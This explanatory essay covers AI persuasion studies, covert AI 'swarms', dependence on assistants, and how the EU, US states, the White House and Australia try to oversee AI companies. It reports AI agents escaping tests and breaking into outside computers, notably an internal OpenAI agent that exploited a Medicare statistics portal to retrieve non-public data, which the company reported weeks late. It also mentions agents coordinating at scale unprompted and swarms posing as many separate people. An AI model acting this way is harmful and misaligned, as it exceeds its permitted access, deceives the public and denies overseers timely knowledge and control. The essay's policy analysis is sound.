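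A later series of experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to research these in advance. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

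The AI won mainly by saying more. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

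AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. People gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking with an AI than after talking with a professional fundraiser.

When the researchers asked people for their opinions again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared within about five months. An effect of 1.9 points is still remarkable after a single chat, and repeated conversations might keep it higher, though the experiments didn't test that.

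### From an experiment to an election

Researchers can pay people to discuss politics for a quarter of an hour, but a campaign has to find voters who will do it unpaid. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. They heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign they would also hear from rivals, relatives and the news. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A chatbot may have a larger effect per person, but an advert can reach millions of people who did not seek it out.

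Suppose a campaign persuaded one voter in twenty to have such a conversation with a chatbot just before polling day, and each conversation had the 2.1-point effect on vote choice that Lin and colleagues measured for Harris. Harris's share of the total vote would rise by about a tenth of a point. That would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but not in any state in 2024. If both campaigns used chatbots equally well, much of the effect would cancel out.

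Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. One is a case study of Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election by a company called Convos, which was describing its own work rather than providing an independent measurement. The results of the US midterms in November 2026 could not show by themselves how many votes such conversations changed. A campaign could find out by using its chatbot only in randomly chosen districts and comparing the results with those elsewhere, but it would have little reason to share the findings with its rivals.

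### Crowds that aren't there

Instead of attracting an audience, a covert operator can join conversations people are already having. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues including Bostrom and Tang warn about "swarms" of AI agents that pose as separate people. The agents could settle into online communities, test messages around the clock, and repeat whatever worked. They could also harass opponents and spread material that later AI models would learn from.

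They could also fake the independence that the jury theorem requires. Someone who sees 200 neighbours complain about a candidate may reasonably take this as 200 separate judgements, even if one operator runs all the accounts. Repeated often enough, such deception could lead to the danger Allen and Weyl call collapse, in which citizens can no longer establish who is speaking or what has happened.

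The record of recent elections is less alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 cases of AI-generated political content from elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. People could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's campaign of fake accounts on Twitter before the 2016 American election. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or votes.

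This is good evidence that AI had little effect on the outcomes of the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about swarms. Most of it concerns fake images or simple posts, whereas the persuasion experiments show that AI persuades best in conversation. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale in July 2026 without anyone asking them to, so a deliberate swarm is technically plausible. The operators of a successful swarm would try to leave no trace, but researchers can't treat the absence of evidence as a sign that one exists.

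Even crude manipulation can do serious harm if people find out about it. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The vote had to be rerun even though the reports did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed.

In her interview with Gultasli, Allen predicts that people will stop trusting what they see online and rely on people they know. She also expects them to become harder to fool as they use AI themselves and learn how easily it can mislead. Both changes would limit what a swarm could do. But if citizens believed only their friends, honest journalists would have as much trouble convincing strangers as liars would, and the country would find it harder to agree on the facts of a war or an epidemic.

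### When the assistant supplies the opinion

People can become dependent on AI without anyone running a campaign to make them so. A voter with a long ballot may ask an assistant to explain each measure and then ask how to vote, and at the next election ask only how to vote. Palfrey argues in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* that the earlier internet buried people in information, while AI offers to analyze it for them. He thinks democracy loses its driving force when people replace informed opinions with AI-generated answers. This is an argument rather than a finding, but researchers have measured several parts of the process.

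Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and found that about 13 per cent of eligible voters had used AI to look for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

An assistant can shift people's views without anyone telling it to persuade. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with a language model. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 points to 4.6, although the researchers had not asked the models to support anyone. Even help with wording can change opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant that favoured one side. Its suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

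A small bias of this kind could matter more than a persuasive campaign, because one popular assistant would push all its users the same way, while rival campaigns push in different directions. If 30 per cent of voters consulted the assistant and it moved 2 per cent of them to the candidate its bias favoured, that candidate would gain 0.6 points, six times the gain from the campaign chatbot in the earlier example. The company might neither intend this nor know about it.

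Most evidence on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike comes from outside politics. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories better on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other. Political opinions might converge in the same way if AI gives many people the same argument, and it is better than what they would have thought of themselves. This is plausible, but a voter with lifelong loyalties has more reason to resist a suggestion than a writer asking for a plot.

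Depending on AI can also weaken people's skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, the same students did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it. Judging a politician's promises is a different skill from algebra, and the study covered only a few lessons. But people get better at both with practice, which they miss if they always ask a chatbot for the answer.

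The fear that dependence on AI is weakening democracy is reasonable, but so far it rests on short experiments. To show that this is happening, researchers would need to follow people's political judgement over several years, and none of these studies did.

### Better information and rival assistants

Optimists about AI advice can reply that it should be compared with the campaign leaflets, partisan television and half-remembered headlines it replaces. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later.

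Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Scientific American, finds it encouraging that people accept facts that contradict what they already believe. In the same article, the philosopher Adina Roskies points out that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate. Costello and colleagues have since shown that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether citizens end up better informed therefore depends heavily on what AI's makers and users tell it to do.

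Competition could help with this. Suppose citizens divide evenly among five assistants and follow their advice, and each assistant is right 80 per cent of the time. If the assistants' errors are independent, most assistants, and so most citizens, will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If the assistants all make the same errors, the figure stays at 80 per cent.

Today's models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Political bias can be widespread too. When Lin and colleagues checked 12 other models, every one made less accurate claims for Trump than for Harris. Competition may also reward assistants that tell users what they want to hear. Citizens would then disagree as much as ever,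 but each would have an assistant defending opinions they had never examined.

How an assistant treats its users matters as much as how many rivals it has. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, and an AI can provide that information without recommending a position. It can also help people talk to each other, as the deliberation tools in Taiwan do. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which an AI suggested ways to rephrase messages during online arguments about a divisive political issue. When one person had this help, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. The AI improved the discussion without changing either person's position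 on the policy.

The Turkish experiment also included a version of the chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. Students who used it did even better in the practice sessions, and on the exam they did about as well as those who had practised without AI. A political assistant could similarly ask what its user thinks before offering the best arguments on each side. Companies could build this now, but someone who asks an assistant the evening before an election how to vote may well prefer one that just answers.

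## Can elected governments govern AI companies?

Citizens may judge their politicians well and still have little say over AI if their governments can't control the companies that build it. Few laws dealt specifically with those companies before 2025, so the past two years have been an early test. Officials need to be able to find out what happens inside a developer without relying on its goodwill, and to force it to change course. An autocracy might manage both, so a democracy passes the test only if public opinion also affects what its officials do.

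### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has gone further than other democracies. Its AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

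A European Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market is probably a bigger threat to Anthropic than a fine, since the company raised about 45 times that much from investors in November.

So far the Commission has only asked questions, the first of which its AI Office sent in late August. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Developers must supply documents showing that they comply, and if these aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from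 the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the office called these first letters "simple" requests, although they were not easy to answer.

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), and had penalised neither company by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January.

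Those proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts some research, and the agents escaped during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply to a model during a test, but do once it gets out and affects the European market. Some lawyers think the rules cover only models already on sale. If they are right, the Commission can regulate the models Europeans buy but not the more capable ones that companies keep for themselves. The arguments about coups and runaway progress are mostly about the models companies keep.

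### American states and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law on the most powerful models, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It makes large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report the most serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers some protection from lawsuits if an independent body approved by the state certified their models. This would encourage companies to accept inspections, but injured people would find it harder to win compensation if the inspectors missed something.

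These laws give officials more information about AI companies than power to change what they do. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 also defines serious incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, so a company might not have to report an agent that broke into a government website without hurting anyone.

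The states have also had to defend their right to make such laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump acted against state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a campaign by the privacy group EPIC, which argues that a president can't cancel a state's law by himself.

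The president can discourage a state from passing an AI law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill next year.

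The federal administration prefers to work with the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it isn't legally binding. The executive order he signed the same day mostly tells officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) says it imposes no duties on companies.

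The accord now at least has some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

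Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that soon collapsed. The accord also gives even an honest auditor no power to make anyone switch off a dangerous model. But Arnold & Porter, a law firm, points out that voluntary promises can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might therefore hold a careless developer to the accord's standards after something goes wrong.

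| | Is it binding? | What officials can find out | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, and enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | Companies' documents and the results of the AI Office's own tests | Safety changes, fines, withdrawal from the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Safety plans and the most serious incidents | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | Fines |
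| White House accord | No | What the companies agree to share | Nothing |

Congress may soon replace part of this patchwork. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a new outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force.

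### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It found a way to send instructions to the portal's server without a password, then read some internal files and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

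Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
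| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address where the public reports security problems, and staff there saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public in late September.

On 6 October an Australian parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The committee has no practical way to compel an American who stays in the United States. Kwon apologised. He said OpenAI had delayed telling anyone about the breach because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it now thought this was a mistake. Information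 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The government could demand very little, because no Australian law required an AI company to report such an incident or let officials inspect the model. The government could ask whether OpenAI had committed a crime, but hacking laws usually require intent, and OpenAI said the breach was an accident. The government's own review therefore suggested options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which wouldn't require prosecutors to show that the company meant harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials.

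On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though one was only to "consider" making incident reports mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. The same day, the government announced plans for binding standards and a new AI safety regulator. Developers would have to report incidents promptly and let independent experts evaluate their models.

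The parliamentary committee's final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises, recommends putting evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". It also recommends that regulators not be allowed to use certain mandatory company reports as grounds for a penalty, though they could still investigate independently. American aviation has long given pilots who report their own mistakes some similar protection from punishment. The government would probably learn more, but it might have to leave some careless companies unpunished. None of the committee's proposals is law yet, and the government isn't expected to introduce legislation before 2027.

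Mandatory reporting would have solved only part of the problem. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach for most of the first 54 days. To shorten that delay, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents, and officials would need enough access to check that they did. The agency could also have run a more secure website, since Kwon said the attack was "not super-sophisticated".

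### Lobbying, China and the state as a customer

The companies reasonably complain that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, gives the example of rules that require a service to check its users' ages while limiting the personal information it may collect to do so. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports Schruers's argument that such conflicts cost small businesses the most. CCIA also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about growth.

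A single national rule could be strong, because Congress could copy the strictest state's law. But industry often asks for a ban on state laws before a national rule is in place. One proposed ban would have lasted three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI".

Lobbyists don't always win. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. Campaign money is harder to resist, because it can influence who holds office. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million behind it. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such spending can work even when the target wins, if it convinces other legislators that a similar bill would make their next campaign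 more expensive. The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Rivalry with China gives politicians a less selfish reason to hold back from regulating AI companies. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, but thinks it has no reason to race even without one. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. That is only one case, and two nuclear powers also came close to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

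The China argument is much stronger against some laws than others. American companies could lose their lead during a long pause in training, but telling Australia about a break-in within three days would hardly slow OpenAI down. Rivalry can even produce tighter rules. In November, members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter export controls on advanced chips.

Governments also want AI for themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) notes that they buy surveillance and security systems from the companies they are supposed to regulate, and so have their own reasons to keep the details secret. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military, defence or national security uses. Australia's government wants to attract investment from American AI companies, and has also been selective about openness. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports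 an accusation that the government had vetted a letter of advice from the supposedly independent parliamentary inquiry.

### What voters say, and whether it counts

Polls find more worry than enthusiasm about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally. In an earlier Pew survey, 58 per cent of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

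In Australia, JWS Research found in August 2026 that 44 per cent of people saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent unsure. The public didn't yet know about the Medicare breach, so the breach can't explain these answers.

None of these questions asked people what they would give up, and someone can want stricter regulation and still vote on rents or immigration. The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer better evidence that AI affects votes, since more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI. But the poll finding combines AI with data centres, and a voter who is angry about a data centre's effect on electricity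 bills doesn't necessarily have a view on superintelligence.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto of an AI bill, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. The 99–1 vote of 2025 shows that such majorities are possible, at least for letting states regulate AI. Agreeing on a federal law will be harder. Common Dreams describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which goes far beyond the reporting and auditing rules in the FRONTIER Act. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

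Public opinion has so far been better at blocking policies than at creating them. It probably helped defeat the ban on state laws, and it may have encouraged Trahan's rewrite, which came 16 days after the election. Australia's government moved quickly, announcing a regulator less than eight weeks after learning about a breach, but it still has to pass the law.

### Whether democracies ever controlled private economic power

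Veitch, a law professor in Hong Kong, thinks all this effort rests on a mistake about history. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that the American Constitution protected private property so strongly that voters were "powerless against owners" even once everyone could vote. Veitch concludes that a democracy that leaves economic power alone is working as designed. He calls the belief that democracy will restrain AI companies the "democracy fallacy".

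He also argues that increasingly autonomous AI falls entirely outside the law. An AI agent isn't a legal person and doesn't fear prison, so applying the law to it would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse. He calls this "a-legality", meaning that an act is neither legal nor illegal because the law's categories don't fit it.

The horse is a poor example, because courts have long made people pay for the damage their animals do. Likewise, Australia doesn't need to deter OpenAI's agent if it can fine OpenAI. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that run on a blockchain and control their own money, since there may be no owner to find. Even then, a government could try to regulate the people who supply the chips and electricity.

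Danielle Allen is more hopeful, and points to Europe's laws and America's old antitrust campaign. She told Gultasli that the United States lacks the capacity to regulate these companies "right now", which she calls a political problem, not a permanent one. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, was one of the antitrust campaign's leading thinkers. He saw very large companies as a threat to self-government as well as to customers.

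The details partly support both of them. Congress outlawed monopolies with the Sherman Act in 1890, but in 1895 the Supreme Court let a company keep control of nearly all the country's sugar refining because it held that manufacturing wasn't commerce between states. Federal courts meanwhile used the Act against striking workers. The government didn't break Standard Oil into 34 companies until 1911, and the break-up made its founder, John D. Rockefeller, even richer because the shares rose. In 1914 Congress passed a stronger antitrust law and created the Federal Trade Commission, partly on Brandeis's advice.

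Polanyi's word "powerless" is therefore too strong. In 1911, Standard Oil's owners lost control of the oil market but kept their property, which counts against Veitch's argument that law could restrain AI's power only by giving up essentials of capitalism such as property rights. Veitch might reply that the owners also kept their wealth, but taking away their control of the market mattered more for democracy.

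Allen's other example, Britain's struggle with the East India Company, is less encouraging. In 1773 Parliament passed its first law to regulate the company's rule in India, but it did not end that rule until 1858, after a huge rebellion. Few British people could vote for most of that time, and the Indians the company had governed got another ruler they couldn't remove.

Antitrust cases can be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

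### What countries without leading AI companies can do

American politicians can at least threaten the AI companies based in their country, but most democracies have no such companies. *AGI and liberal democracy*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what "AI middle powers" might do to preserve liberal democracy.

Elected governments can put conditions on what AI companies want from them, such as land, water and electricity for data centres. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry recommended letting companies train models in Australia only if Australian security agencies get early access to the models. A company can avoid such a condition by training its models elsewhere. The committee therefore suggests that developers abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the international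 network of AI safety institutes.

Britain already has one of the best of these institutes, but its access to models depends on the companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and of any power to stop dangerous work. The committee's MPs want a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training as well as block products, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The regulator could pause training only in Britain, though it could keep models trained abroad off the British market.

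Whether a company accepts a country's rules depends on how much it would lose by leaving. If obeying them would cost a developer $2 billion a year and its sales there bring in $1 billion of profit, it would rather leave. If ten such countries adopted the same rules, so that complying once satisfied them all, it would lose $10 billion a year by leaving and would probably stay. The EU already has this advantage because it makes rules for 27 countries. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan could get some of it by copying each other's requirements.

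Countries can also reduce their dependence on the companies. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5 per cent levy on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators to pay for public computing. Applied to $20 billion of revenue in Australia, the levy would raise $500 million a year. That could let Australian scientists run open models on machines that no foreign company can switch off, and give a regulator the computers it needs to test companies' claims. It wouldn't be enough to pay for a rival to GPT-6 Astra.
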